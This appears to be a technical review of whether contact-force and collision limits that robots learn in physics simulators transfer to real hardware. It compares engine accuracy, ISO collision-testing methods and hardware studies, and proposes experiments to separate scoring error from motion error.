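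In clutter, a margin can also rule out every path to the target. A link 60 mm wide with a 35 mm margin on each side needs a 130 mm opening. In *A Tactile-based Interactive Motion Planner for Robots in Unknown Cluttered Environments* (2025), Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested a robot in a cabinet with no collision-free path. The robot used touch sensors and pushed objects aside, which gave it 37.5 percent more room to move. At speeds of 0.01 to 0.07 m/s, its initial contact force was about 1 newton. A ban on contact would have kept the robot from finishing the task, even though the contacts were very light.

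A cost based only on distance treats a light touch and a blow the same, since the gap is zero in both cases. Adding a speed limit near obstacles helps, as does SPiDR's race-car cost, which penalizes kinetic energy inside an obstacle. But both still treat a slow, light touch the same as a slow, hard push, so the designer still needs a force cap.

### Separate limits for intended and unintended contact

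A common reply is to forbid only the contacts that the task doesn't need. Lee and colleagues give their arm two modes. In Engage mode, which is used for grasping, the tool may touch things but the rest of the arm may not. Protective mode forbids all contact. In simulation, the arm succeeded at 82.5 percent of its tasks in Engage mode and 67.3 percent in Protective mode, so forbidding tool contact all the time would make the arm fail considerably more often. But Engage mode lets the tool touch anything, including a glass next to the object it is grasping.

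*IMPACT* (2025) instead distinguishes acceptable from unacceptable contact by the object touched. It uses a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, to plan paths that touch other objects only where the contact is acceptable. A robot might then push a cushion aside but avoid a wine glass. Safety therefore depends partly on judging the objects correctly.

A designer who allows contact has to decide how hard it may be. *Gentle Object Retraction in Dense Clutter* (2025) is about pulling objects out of a crowded space, where there is almost never a path without contact. It limits the impulse of the total force on the arm to 20.8 newton-seconds and the impulse of the strongest force on the touch sensors to 4.8 newton-seconds. It needs both limits because the total doesn't measure how hard each contact is, and the touch sensors don't cover the whole arm. But our link's bumps on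 the soft and stiff shelves would both stay within these limits, since each has an impulse of only 2 newton-seconds.

The permitted force can also be an input to the policy. *Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion* (2026) uses this approach to train a policy to adjust how firmly it advances a part. A separate controller can handle the contact instead, such as the one Nguyen, Kim and Lee trained in *Learning Reflexive Behavior for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026), which responds to contact without a force sensor, using only the recent history of the robot's state. For tasks like these, the designer can keep simulated force out of the limits on unintended contact, but a policy that learns in simulation how hard to press still depends on the simulator's contact model.

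## Do simulated impacts match measured ones?

A policy that learns in simulation to keep its contact forces below 150 newtons will do so on hardware only if simulated forces roughly match real ones. Few researchers have checked this directly. Most tests of simulated collisions instead compare where an object goes after a real collision with where it goes in simulation. Physics engines match the real motion fairly well when objects slide or land with little bounce, but much less well when they rebound.

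### Fitting engines to real impacts

In an early test of contact models outside any physics engine, *Fundamental Limitations in Performance and Interpretability of Common Planar Rigid-Body Contact Models* (2017), Fazeli, Zapolsky and colleagues fitted six common rigid-body models to recorded impacts of an object moving in a plane. According to the companion paper, *Learning Data-Efficient Rigid-Body Contact Models* (2017), all six have the same two parameters. Restitution sets the impulse away from the surface and friction sets the sideways impulse, but each model uses the two numbers differently. Fazeli and colleagues found an upper bound on how well any rigid-body model could fit the impacts. They also found the best-fitting parameters hard to interpret physically, so the friction a designer measures on a real shelf may not be the right value to enter in a simulator.

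Acosta and colleagues tested three whole physics engines, Drake, MuJoCo and Bullet, in three dimensions. They used recordings of 550 tosses of a 10 cm, 0.37 kg acrylic cube onto a wooden table. They simulated every toss in each engine from the real cube's starting position and velocity, then fitted the engine's friction, stiffness and damping to the recordings.

| | Drake | MuJoCo | Bullet |
|---|---|---|---|
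| Average position error, as a share of cube width | 13.5% | 25.1% | 14.9% |
| Average rotation error | 16.5° | 21.7° | 16.5° |
| Best-fitting friction (a tilt test gave 0.18) | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

The position errors are between 14 and 25 mm, which is small for predicting roughly where a cube will land but as large as many safety margins. The team fitted and scored each engine on the same tosses, but this probably lowered the errors very little, because each engine had only three adjustable parameters.

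The real cube hardly bounced (its restitution coefficient was about 0.125), and in Drake and Bullet it bounced even less. This usually made little difference, but occasionally the simulated cube slid where the real one had bounced, and it came to rest on a different face. In MuJoCo the cube bounced more but sank deeper into the table. Its contacts lasted longer than in the other engines and had lower peak forces, and no setting corrected this across all the tosses. All three engines failed to reproduce some tosses, often when an edge or corner struck the table with friction. Isaac Gym did so poorly without adjustable softness that the team left it out.

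The second data set came from 22 jumps by Cassie, a two-legged robot. Acosta's team started each simulation just before landing, applied the motor torques recorded on the real robot, and compared 50 ms of motion around the impact. They used only Drake and MuJoCo, because Bullet couldn't natively model the inertia of Cassie's motors and gearboxes. Both engines reproduced the pelvis's vertical speed well, including how quickly it changed during the impact. They were less accurate when Cassie landed on the backs of its feet. The simulated robot then twisted too sharply, perhaps because a simulated point contact can't resist twisting as a real foot can.

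Acosta and colleagues conclude from these results that the engines capture most of the motion over a wide range of contact settings, so designers needn't identify those settings in detail, and that simulation can be a suitable tool for designing and checking controllers in tasks with many impacts. The same data also give reason for caution, since even fitted engines generally failed to reproduce elasticity, and the best friction values in Bullet and Drake were far from the measured one. Capturing most of the motion matters more for a robot that has to land on its feet, while these errors matter more for an arm that might knock a jar into a glass.

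### Sliding and bouncing in newer engines

Newer measurements also show that simulators are least accurate for rebounds. For *GAUGE*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) filmed real objects with 16 motion-capture cameras and simulated the same scenes in Isaac Sim, Genesis and Newton, using MuJoCo as Newton's rigid-body solver. They measured the objects' friction and restitution separately and left the engines' other settings at their defaults.

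Real trials of the same experiment differ from each other, so Wang's team divided each simulation's error by the typical distance between one real trial and the average of all real trials. A value below 1 means the simulation came closer to that average than a typical real trial did.

| Experiment | Isaac Sim | Genesis | Newton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal cube sliding down a slope | 0.61 | 0.58 | 1.95 |
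| Metal cube on a turntable | 0.17 | 0.57 | 20.04 |
| Plastic tetrahedron falling on a slope | 1.26 | 1.60 | 1.75 |
| Falling plastic wedges and pyramids | 1.53 | 10.04 | 6.05 |
| Bouncing rubber ball | 15.63 | 22.50 | 22.71 |

The team also simulated a Newton's cradle, a row of hanging metal balls. When the ball at one end strikes the row, the ball at the other end swings out. Isaac Sim passed on about a fifth as much momentum as the real cradle, and Newton about a quarter as much. Genesis didn't produce a usable run.

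These errors are much larger than those in the cube tosses, partly because the two teams asked different questions. Acosta's team tuned the engines and used time steps of about 0.7 ms. Wang and colleagues wanted to know how an engine performs with its default settings, and used steps of about 5.6 ms, which is closer to what many training programs use. The longer step may account for some of the error in the bouncing ball, but the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of the default contact settings.

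Simulators can also get spin wrong. In the block-striking experiments behind CLASH, He and colleagues found that MuJoCo predicted the loss of linear speed reasonably well but not the loss of rotational speed. A simulated jar that leaves a collision at the right linear speed but with the wrong spin can still roll or tip in the wrong direction.

### Accurate motion with the wrong force

Neither Acosta's nor Wang's team measured contact force. The cube tosses suggest that a simulator's contact force could be badly wrong even when the motion is about right, though Acosta and colleagues don't draw that conclusion.

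Above a certain threshold, changing the stiffness barely affected how well an engine reproduced the cube tosses. The best fit in Drake had a stiffness of 10,800 N/m, and the search allowed values up to 100,000 N/m. But if the cube lands flat at 1 m/s and the contact acts as a simple spring without damping, peak force grows with the square root of stiffness, from 63 newtons at the lower value to 192 newtons at the higher one. If both values fit equally well, we can't determine from the tosses whether this landing would exceed a limit of 150 newtons.

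The motion reveals little about stiffness because the two landings look nearly the same. The cube sinks in by 5.9 mm at the lower stiffness and 1.9 mm at the higher one, a difference of 4 mm, which is smaller than the average position error of 13.5 mm. The contact lasts 18 ms at the lower stiffness and 6 ms at the higher one. The recordings contain 148 positions a second, or one every 6.8 ms, so the entire shorter contact could fall between two of them.

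Because force is mass times acceleration, motion can in principle reveal force if it is measured fast enough and on the part that hits. The Cassie recordings, at 2,000 readings a second, come closer to this. If a simulated pelvis slows down at the right rate, the total force on the feet can't be wildly wrong, at least when averaged over the tens of milliseconds that the landing takes. But Cassie has rubber pads on its feet and springs in its legs, which spread an impact out before it reaches the pelvis. The score also weighted the speed of the pelvis 10,000 times as heavily as the speed of the toe joints. A short spike of force at the foot could therefore be wrong with little effect on the score, and in fact MuJoCo's score for Cassie hardly depended on stiffness.

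*HOForce* (2026) supports the inference with a different kind of evidence. It reconstructs the motion and forces of a hand handling an object from a video with depth. The researchers applied forces found in MuJoCo to 21 recorded insertions in two other engines, PyBullet (Bullet's Python version) and Isaac Sim. None of the insertions succeeded in either engine. After the researchers adapted the forces to each engine, 19 of the 21 succeeded in each. Much the same motion therefore required different forces in different engines, and at most one of these sets of forces can be right. However, insertion is a sensitive task, so the differences may have been small.

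Feedback control can also hide an error in force. *RoboColiseum* (2026) reports position and torque errors separately because a strong controller keeps a simulated arm on its path even if the model of the arm is wrong. Suppose a controller applies 1,000 newton-metres of torque per radian of position error. If the simulation omits a load of 5 newton-metres, the joint angle changes by only 0.3 degrees. Half a metre from the joint, that load corresponds to a contact force of 10 newtons.

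Physics engines differ in how hard they push apart two bodies that already overlap. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) describes a test in which a simulated 10-gram can starts out partly inside the floor of a basket. From a depth of 10 mm, the can leaves at 0.04 m/s in PhysX and 0.24 m/s in MuJoCo. From 20 mm, it leaves faster in PhysX, at 4.20 m/s compared with 1.05 m/s in MuJoCo. Neither engine's result can be checked against a measurement, because real cans don't start out inside a basket's floor.

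### Comparisons of force

*Proprioceptive Finger Force Estimation for Reliable Box Manipulation* (Cha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated and measured force directly. A robot finger tapped a flat surface three times while a sensor recorded the force. The team then gave a simulated finger in MuJoCo the same commands, starting pose, controller settings and effort limit. The two force curves had different shapes, and the root-mean-square difference between them was 5.3 newtons. That is a large error for delicate work, since the team chose a threshold of 6 newtons per finger for gripping cardboard boxes.

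This figure compares the whole force curves, not just their peaks, so a simulated tap of exactly the right strength would still count as wrong if it came slightly late. If the team recorded the taps at 90 readings a second, as it did its other force data, the readings could also have missed the top of a short peak. Cha and colleagues name the contact model, the flexibility of the hardware and the response of the motors as possible causes of the mismatch. They didn't separate the effects of these causes, and they tested only one finger with one sequence of taps.

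Their box experiment shows why task success is a poor substitute for measuring force. With fixed finger commands, the robot placed all ten boxes on a shelf but damaged the seams of three. When it adjusted each finger according to the estimated force, it again placed all ten but damaged none.

A more extensive calibration relates simulated and real forces to each other without matching them in newtons. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Reality Gap*, trained policies in simulation for a five-finger hand that has touch sensors but no torque sensors in its joints. They pressed on each fingertip with varying force. On the real hand they recorded the motor current and the force at the fingertip, and in simulation they recorded the joint torque and the simulated force. In both cases, force rose roughly in proportion to the other quantity. They then divided every value by the largest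 one observed on its own side:

$$\frac{I_{\text{real}}}{I_{\max}} \approx \frac{F_{\text{real}}}{F_{\max,\text{real}}}, \qquad \frac{\tau_{\text{sim}}}{\tau_{\max}} \approx \frac{F_{\text{sim}}}{F_{\max,\text{sim}}}.$$

Here $I$ is the motor current, $\tau$ the joint torque and $F$ the contact force. The policy receives the simulated ratio during training and the real ratio on the robot. Suppose the largest force is 40 newtons in simulation and 20 newtons on the real hand. The calibration then treats 20 newtons in simulation and 10 newtons on the real hand as equal, because both give a reading of 0.5. This works for a command such as "grip at half strength", but a policy that learned to stay below 15 newtons in simulation would stay below 7.5 newtons on the real hand.

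The relative forces were still useful. On the real hand, a policy with all its sensor inputs turned a cube by 90 degrees an average of 25.1 times in a row, compared with 13.2 without the contact-force input. Zhao and colleagues also plotted real and simulated forces during this task and describe their distributions as highly similar. The longer first version of the work, *Closing the Reality Gap* (2025), also describes a close match, but neither version gives an error in newtons.

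Both versions compute the simulated force at each touch sensor using a linear spring model. The first version justifies this by noting that the fingertip's rubber is nearly linear under the forces of ordinary manipulation, but a hard impact could push the rubber beyond that range. The calibration used slowly applied loads, so it provides no evidence about impacts of any strength.

### How safety testers measure a collision

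The most systematic measurements of collision force come from workplaces where robots and people share a space. According to the safety consultancy IBF Solutions, the international standard for industrial robot applications, ISO 10218-2:2025, sets limits for quasi-static contact, where the robot clamps a body part that can't get away, and transient contact, where it pushes a body part that is free to move. The standard limits both pressure, which matters most for sharp edges, and force, which matters most for broad surfaces such as a padded arm.

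Much of this material used to be in ISO/TS 15066, the technical specification behind the speed formula for collisions with people. The Robot Report, a trade publication, reports that the 2025 revision of ISO 10218 incorporated the specification's requirements for robots that work alongside people. A separate document, ISO/PAS 5672, specifies how to measure and analyse forces and pressures and what characteristics the measuring device must have (ISO, 2023). Vincent and Dossogne, in *Testing pressure and force in collaborative robot applications*, say it expands on the test methods in an annex to the draft of ISO 10218-2. ISO/PAS 5672 applies to professional use, so it wouldn't cover an arm fetching jars in a private kitchen.

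For the test, an engineer drives the robot into a force gauge that imitates a body part. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) describes one such gauge, which measures from 20 to 500 newtons with an error of at most 3 newtons. It starts recording when the force reaches 20 newtons and takes 1,000 readings a second for five seconds. A layer of damping material on top imitates the flesh of a particular body region. The researchers put the gauge on a sliding mass with very little friction, weighing 5.3 kg in all, to imitate a body part that can move away.

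The measured force depends partly on how soft the gauge is. *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) gives its gauge's spring constant as 75,000 N/m. If we ignore the damping layer and treat our 2 kg link as rigid, a bump at 0.5 m/s would register about 194 newtons, compared with 1,000 newtons on our stiff shelf. The lower reading is appropriate for collisions with people, who are softer than shelves, but a designer can't use it to predict the force on a shelf or on the robot's own joints.

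*Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) reports 60 clamping impacts at 0.4 m/s, with an average force of 98 ± 44 newtons against a limit of 140 newtons. The paper estimates that the forces would have been about 20 percent higher without the extra foam on the gauge. A simulation of this test would have to include the foam as well as the robot.

The force also depends on where in its workspace the robot strikes, since the arm's effective mass changes with its pose. *3D Collision-Force-Map* therefore used 98 measurements per robot. It discarded any reading above the gauge's limit of 500 newtons, so the hardest impacts are missing from its data. *ISO/TS 15066* (2022), a study of how different interpretations of the specification affect risk assessment, compared measured forces with those calculated from the specification's formulas. In one position,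 the calculated forces for the UR10e and the TM5 were more than 100 newtons too low.

Physics engines should do better on this last point, because they calculate the inertia of the whole arm in every pose. So if the arm model is accurate and the engine uses the gauge's known spring constant, most of the remaining error in force must come from the contact model, its damping or the time step.

### An experiment that would settle the question

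The literature lacks an experiment that records force and motion in the same impacts and compares both with several engines' predictions. A robot arm could strike a soft pad, a safety gauge and a hard plate. Researchers would measure each surface's stiffness separately, by pressing on it slowly with known loads, rather than infer it from the collisions they wanted to predict. They would vary the arm's speed and pose, and repeat each impact perhaps 20 times, as Wang and colleagues did, to find out how much real impacts differ under the same conditions.

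The force sensor would have to be fast. At 1,000 readings a second, a sensor takes about 16 readings during our link's bump against the gauge, which is enough. But the bump against the stiff shelf lasts only 3.1 ms. If the two nearest readings fall half a millisecond on either side of the peak, the sensor underestimates the peak force by 12 percent. At 10,000 readings a second, this error nearly disappears, provided that the sensor doesn't ring or smooth the signal.

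The researchers could then run the simulations in three ways:

- Enter the measured stiffness, damping and friction, and predict the force without any fitting.
- Fit the parameters to the motion alone, as Acosta's team did, and predict the force.
- Fit them to the force in gentle impacts, and predict the force in hard ones.

Each impact would need to be simulated at both the time step that designers use in training and a much shorter one. The results should give peak force, impulse and duration separately, since an engine can calculate the impulse correctly but not the peak force.

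If measured parameters were enough to predict the peak force, the error would come mainly from wrong parameter values. Designers could then keep their current engines and either measure the surfaces a robot will touch or train across a range of stiffness that covers them. If the prediction were good only with short time steps, the remedy would be more computation or a better solver. But if no stiffness and damping reproduced the peak, the duration and the rebound together, the error would lie in the contact model itself. Randomizing those parameters might not cover it, and a force limit would need a better contact model, force data from hardware, or an objective that leaves out simulated force. If engines fitted to motion equally well predicted very different forces, existing benchmarks such as the cube tosses couldn't show that a force limit is safe.

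## Do collision limits learned in simulation hold on hardware?

Several robots trained only in simulation have stayed within limits on joint angle, speed or torque when run on hardware. There is much less evidence that they stay within limits on contact force. In one large study of robotic assembly, the average force stayed low, but typical peak forces exceeded the highest threshold used in training.

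### Scoring error and motion error

A simulator can predict the wrong movement, and it can charge the wrong cost for a movement it predicts correctly. Let $C(\text{motion}, \text{score})$ be a policy's average cost when the motion comes from one world, real or simulated, and the cost function from either the same world or the other. The gap between real and simulated cost is then

$$C(\text{real},\text{real}) - C(\text{sim},\text{sim}) = \underbrace{C(\text{real},\text{real}) - C(\text{real},\text{sim})}_{\text{scoring error}} + \underbrace{C(\text{real},\text{sim}) - C(\text{sim},\text{sim})}_{\text{motion error}}.$$

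$C(\text{real},\text{sim})$ is the score the physics engine would give the real robot's behavior. For a force score, we could find it by starting the engine from the robot's real position and speed just before each contact and recording the force it computes.

Suppose our 2 kg link bumps the shelf at 0.5 m/s in four reaches out of ten, both in simulation and in reality, so the motion error is zero. Suppose also that the simulated shelf is the soft one from the earlier comparison and the real shelf is the stiff one, so the peak force is 100 newtons in simulation and 1,000 newtons in reality. If each bump above 150 newtons counts as one violation, the policy averages 0 violations per reach in simulation and 0.4 in reality, and the whole difference is scoring error. With a limit of 0.1 violations per reach, the policy would have no violations in simulation but four times the allowed rate in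 the kitchen.

A clearance cost usually has the opposite problem. If the real arm swings 15 mm wider than the simulated one, it might pass the shelf with 10 mm to spare instead of 25 mm. With a margin of 20 mm, the cost at that moment is 10 instead of 0. Simulation and hardware both calculate the cost by subtracting the gap from the margin, so the difference comes entirely from motion error, provided the robot measures the gap accurately.

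The two errors can also cancel. Suppose the real shelf's stiffness is 320,000 N/m, but the real arm lags behind its commands and hits the shelf at 0.125 m/s instead of 0.5 m/s. The real peak force is then 100 newtons, the same as in the simulation with the soft shelf. A designer who compared only these two forces would conclude that the simulator was accurate. If a technician later fixed the lag, the arm would hit the shelf with a peak force of 400 newtons under the same policy.

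SPiDR (As et al.) assumes the same cost function in simulation and on the real robot, so its bound on the real cost covers motion error but not scoring error. Dejavu (Tangri and Calliess) makes the same assumption, but it does less harm there because Dejavu tests each new policy on costs logged by the real robot. A scoring error can then go undetected only if the robot's sensors understate the force.

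### Why training makes the gap larger

A simulator that is right on average gives an unbiased estimate of collisions for a policy picked at random, but training selects policies by reward. Where contact saves time, a policy earns more reward if it can make more contact without exceeding the collision limit in simulation. Training therefore favors policies whose collisions the simulator understates.

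Suppose the arm can take any of 100 routes past the shelf. On each route, it saves time by leaning harder on things until the simulated cost reaches the limit of 5. The simulator predicts the motion correctly, but its cost estimate for each route has a random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. Training chooses the fastest route, which is the one with the most real contact and therefore the one whose cost the simulator underestimates most.

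If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the largest of 100 averages 2.5 standard deviations. The real cost of the chosen policy is therefore about 10, twice the limit, even though the simulator has no overall bias. A more thorough search makes the result less safe, because with 10,000 routes the largest error averages about 3.9 standard deviations and the real cost rises to nearly 13.

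In practice, neighbouring routes touch the same surfaces, so their errors are similar and the effect is smaller than in this example. The effect disappears if contact earns no reward, because the best policy then stays clear of the shelf. But it can be severe when an engine has a consistent flaw, such as the one that let policies push pegs through walls in the assembly work of Tang's team.

*SPiDR* (As et al.) describes the same danger in an appendix, where it says that a mismatch in the dynamics may lead the policy to often visit states whose cost the simulator understates. The paper also reports how much the cost rose when a policy moved from its training simulator to an altered one. In all six simulated tasks, ordinary domain randomization understated the cost in the altered simulator compared with SPiDR. This fits the argument but doesn't isolate the effect of training, since the altered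 simulator might have raised the cost of any policy. Isolating it would require comparing the trained policies with policies that weren't optimized in the training simulator.

Designers can reduce the problem by making training stop short of the limit. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, did this for legged robots with a logarithmic barrier. Their policy maximises

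$$J(\pi) + \frac{1}{t}\sum_k \log\big(d_k - C_k(\pi)\big),$$

where $C_k$ is the cost of constraint $k$, $d_k$ is its limit and $t$ sets how sharply the barrier rises. The pressure to reduce a cost is $1/\big(t\,(d_k - C_k)\big)$, so it doubles whenever the remaining margin halves. A Lagrange multiplier, by comparison, lets its price fall as soon as the cost is below the limit.

In simulation, the barrier kept the joint-angle cost at 0.015, below its limit of 0.025. P3O, a method that stops penalizing a cost once it is within its limit, finished at exactly 0.025. The designer can adjust the barrier's margin by changing $t$. The cost was 0.004 with $t = 10$ and 0.023 with $t = 1000$. With a simulated cost of 0.015, the real cost could be two-thirds higher before the robot broke the limit. That margin is enough for a modest motion error, but not for a bump to which the engine assigns no cost.

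### Joint limits on legged robots

Kim's team trained controllers in RaiSim with 11 constraints, including one limiting contact on any part of the robot except its feet. The team then walked Raibo, a four-legged robot, along a hiking route and around a campus, and collected about 25 minutes of sensor data.

In *CaT*, Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) used a simpler method to train another four-legged robot, Solo-12, in Isaac Gym. When the robot violates a constraint, the training program scales down all its future reward in proportion to the violation. For example, if a foot hits the ground with 60 newtons when the limit is 50, and the largest recent excess is about 40, the robot loses 10/40, or a quarter, of its future reward. Penalties were strictest for knee or base collisions and excessive foot forces, while torque-limit violations reduced future reward by at most a quarter.

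The table compares simulated and real results for both robots. Raibo's figures are average costs per step, and Solo-12's are shares of the time.

| Robot and quantity | Limit | In simulation | On hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raibo, joint angle | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.007 |
| Raibo, joint speed | 0.025 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Raibo, joint torque | 0.025 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Raibo, contact away from the feet | 0.025 | 0.002 | not measured |
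| Solo-12, joint torque | 3 N m | over the limit 0.5% of the time | 0.5% or 1.7% |
| Solo-12, foot force | 50 N | not reported | not reported |
| Solo-12, knee or base collision | none allowed | not reported | not reported |

The joint limits transferred well, but the table has no hardware figure for any limit on contact. On hardware, Kim and colleagues checked only the quantities that Raibo's sensors measure directly. The simulated rate of body contact is encouraging, since the real rate could be twelve times as high and still meet the limit. But the limit is generous, since it would allow about 37 seconds of contact between the robot's body and the ground over 25 minutes.

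Joint torque is a favorable case because it can be scored with almost no error. Solo-12's policy chooses a target angle for each joint, and a controller computes the torque from the joint's distance to that target and its speed. The designers set the controller's stiffness to 4 newton-metres per radian, so a slow joint reaches 3 newton-metres when it is 0.75 radians from its target. The formula is the same in simulation and on the robot. A torque limit is therefore close to a limit on the joint's distance from its target, and it can hold even if the simulated impact at the foot is wrong.

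Solo-12's foot-force limit doesn't have this advantage. The simulation used 5 ms steps, so if the engine computes force by dividing the impulse by the step length, a reading of 50 newtons corresponds to an impulse of 0.25 newton-seconds. A real footfall that delivered the same impulse in 2 ms would average 125 newtons. Solo-12's controller is deliberately soft, which should help absorb impacts, but without a hardware measurement we can't tell whether its feet stayed below the limit.

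The comparison between simulation and hardware isn't exact for either robot. Raibo's real routes didn't exactly match the simulated terrain. Solo-12's simulated torque figure comes from flat ground, while the real robot climbed stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as its body. The hardware test was large, with 160 attempts per policy version, but external cameras tracked the robot and the researchers supplied the surrounding terrain heights from a known map. A robot relying on its own cameras might step in the wrong place more often.

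A low violation rate can also mean that the robot avoided the difficult part of the task. In a test of climbing stairs sideways, one version of Solo-12's policy exceeded the torque limit only 0.3 percent of the time, but it succeeded in just 42.5 percent of attempts because it often did not step onto the stairs. Another version succeeded in 85 percent of attempts but exceeded the limit 1.8 percent of the time. Climbing the stairs conflicted with staying under the torque limit, and a similar conflict might arise for an arm that can reach its target faster by shoving things aside.

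Joint limits don't always hold, either. Training with ordinary domain randomization failed to keep SPiDR's four-legged robot within them, and the H1 humanoid tested by Muraccioli's team violated its constraints about ten times a second. The successes on Raibo and Solo-12 show that these limits can transfer without training on hardware, but a designer still has to check each policy.

### A force limit in robotic assembly

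The most informative hardware experiment on force limits comes from *FORGE* (Noseworthy, Tang and colleagues, 2024), which trained a Franka Panda arm in Isaac Gym to insert a peg, mesh a gear and thread a nut. The policy receives a force threshold as an input and loses reward at every step in proportion to any force at the gripper above that threshold. The weight on this penalty is fixed, so the threshold isn't a cost limit in the CMDP sense. Training sampled thresholds between 5 and 10 newtons and randomized friction, part mass and the stiffness of the arm's controller.

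The team then ran 855 real trials, 45 for each combination of task and training method. The baseline in the table had no force input, force penalty or randomization. Two other versions had force input and randomization but no force penalty. One used the same controller stiffness as the full method, and the other used a softer setting.

| | Peg | Gear | Nut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method: success | 84% | 98% | 69% |
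| Full method: mean force | 5.5 N | 8.0 N | 7.8 N |
| Full method: peak force | 12.8 N | 15.1 N | 14.5 N |
| Baseline: peak force | 17.9 N | 18.3 N | 17.3 N |
| No penalty, same stiffness: peak force | 16.6 N | 15.7 N | none reported |
| No penalty, softer controller: peak force | 11.9 N | 11.0 N | none reported |

Training with force made the arm gentler, and it succeeded more often than the baseline in all three tasks. But the full method's average peak force was above 10 newtons in every task, so the force sometimes exceeded every threshold used in training. There are no results for the nut without the penalty because the nut always slipped out of the gripper.

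Noseworthy and colleagues conclude that the policy stays within its force threshold from a separate peg test, in which they set the threshold to 7.5 newtons and varied the controller's stiffness. They plotted the mean force of each trial, which stayed consistently low. This is a fair test of how hard the arm pushes in general, but it doesn't test the quantity in the penalty, which applies to every step above the threshold. In the main peg trials, the peak force was 2.3 times the mean. The policy also acts only 15 times a second, so a short peak can be over before it responds.

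The softer controller produced lower peak forces than the full method, even though its policy was trained without a force penalty. But it succeeded less often, in 64 percent of peg trials and 82 percent of gear trials. At equal stiffness, the penalty reduced peak force by 23 percent for the peg but only 4 percent for the gear. The controller's stiffness on the real arm therefore affected peak force at least as much as training with the force penalty in simulation.

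The arm has no force sensor at the gripper, so the team could only infer the contact force from torque sensors in the joints. The paper also doesn't report how often the simulated policy exceeded its threshold, so we can't calculate the gap between simulation and hardware.

The best evidence that the force threshold transferred comes from a plastic snap-fit buckle that needs 15 newtons to close, which provides a rough check on force independent of the joint sensors. The researchers started the threshold at 7.5 newtons and raised it by 5 after each failed attempt. In ten repetitions, the buckle closed nine times on the third attempt, with a threshold of 17.5 newtons, and once on the second, at 12.5. Of the 20 attempts with a threshold below 15 newtons, only one closed the buckle.

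This test also shows that the policy responds to the threshold, because the assembly arm pushed harder on the buckle when the threshold rose. *Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion* explains that this needs a separate check because a policy that ignores its limit will still appear to comply more often when a tester relaxes the limit. In that study, a policy without the limit as an input could still complete the task, but it didn't adapt enough to satisfy the tightest limit from training.

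Closing a buckle requires a steady push, which a physics engine can model correctly even if it gets impacts wrong. The buckle result is encouraging for force limits on slow insertion, but it doesn't show whether our link would stay below 150 newtons when it hits a shelf.

### How many studies measured force

Later work has added some force measurements. Mulkana and colleagues reported results for handovers both in simulation and on hardware. Over 1,000 simulated episodes, their policy had a safety violation rate of 0.20 percent and succeeded 87 percent of the time. A Lagrangian method had the same violation rate but succeeded 56 percent of the time. Constrained Policy Optimization had a violation rate of 2.41 percent and succeeded 33 percent of the time.

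On the real arm, none of the 360 handovers exceeded 10 newtons. This is a good safety record, but it is weak evidence that the simulated violation rate was correct. If the real rate matched the simulated 0.20 percent, the arm would have about a 49 percent chance of completing 360 handovers without a violation. If the real rate were four times as high, the chance would still be about 6 percent. The arm's energy filter may also have helped keep the forces low.

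*Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks* also used a force sensor on a real arm, but it tested each policy only three times, and a controller restricted the arm's energy. Both studies had safeguards outside the policy, which make it harder to judge how well the learned limit transferred.

Of six hardware studies of limits or force thresholds learned in simulation, these two measured contact force, and Noseworthy and colleagues inferred it from joint torques. The SPiDR, Raibo and Solo-12 studies did not report contact force from their robots. None of the six separated scoring error from motion error, though six studies are too few to represent the whole field.

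A very large number of simulated runs can't replace these measurements. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) sets hard constraints against falls, contact away from the feet and excessive impact force for a legged robot that also handles objects. It reports no violations in 5,000 evaluation episodes, apparently all simulated. If those episodes are independent, the simulated violation rate is very probably below 0.06 percent. But if the physics engine understates impact forces, another 5,000 episodes will contain the same error.

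The lunar study also points out a weakness in measuring how long a robot exceeds a limit, as the Solo-12 team did for torque. A brief, slight excess can count the same as a brief, violent one, though the risks are very different. How often the robot violated the study's less strict constraints also depended on the terrain. It violated one of them 15.1 percent of the time on the hardest simulated hills and 11.7 percent on the easiest. A hardware test on easy ground can therefore make a policy look safer than it is.

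### One policy, several engines and an instrumented robot

Researchers could test whether the limits hold by training one policy under one force limit and recording the same collision measure in several physics engines and on a real robot. For example, a robot arm could reach past a shelf under a limit of 0.1 hard bumps per reach, where a hard bump is any contact above 150 newtons. The training should give the arm a reason to touch the shelf, for instance by making the shortest path run along its edge. Otherwise the policy would learn to avoid contact, and researchers would learn nothing about force from the test.

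After training, the researchers would freeze the policy and run it 300 times each in the training engine, in two or three other engines, and on the real arm. The real shelf would rest on a force sensor that takes about 10,000 readings a second, and cameras or joint sensors would record the arm's motion. If each reach takes ten seconds, the hardware runs would need less than an hour of motion. Three hundred reaches would be enough to tell a policy exactly at its limit from one with twice the permitted rate, because the first would produce about 30 hard bumps, give or take 5, and the second about 60.

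The researchers could then calculate $C(\text{real},\text{sim})$. For each real contact, they would start the training engine from the position and speed recorded just before the impact and log the force it computes. They would also check the rest of the recorded path for contacts that the engine would report but that never happened. Suppose the training engine gives 0.10 hard bumps per reach on its own motion and 0.15 on the real motion, while the sensor records 0.30. The motion error is then 0.05 and the scoring error is 0.15. Randomizing masses and delays might correct the motion error, but not the scoring error.

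Scripted bumps would show how much training had increased the engine's underestimate of contact force. The arm would hit the shelf at the same range of speeds and angles as under the trained policy, but at points the researchers had chosen in advance. If the engine underestimated the trained policy's forces more than the scripted ones, the policy had probably learned to hit the shelf in places where the engine's forces were too low.

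Running the policy in the other engines would show whether designers can catch the problem without a robot. If one of them produced 0.30 hard bumps per reach where the training engine produced 0.10, a quick check in a second engine would have exposed the unsafe policy. If all the engines produced 0.10 and the sensor still recorded 0.30, they would share an error that comparing simulators could not reveal. The researchers should also repeat each simulation with much shorter time steps, in case the engines agree only because they use the same step length.
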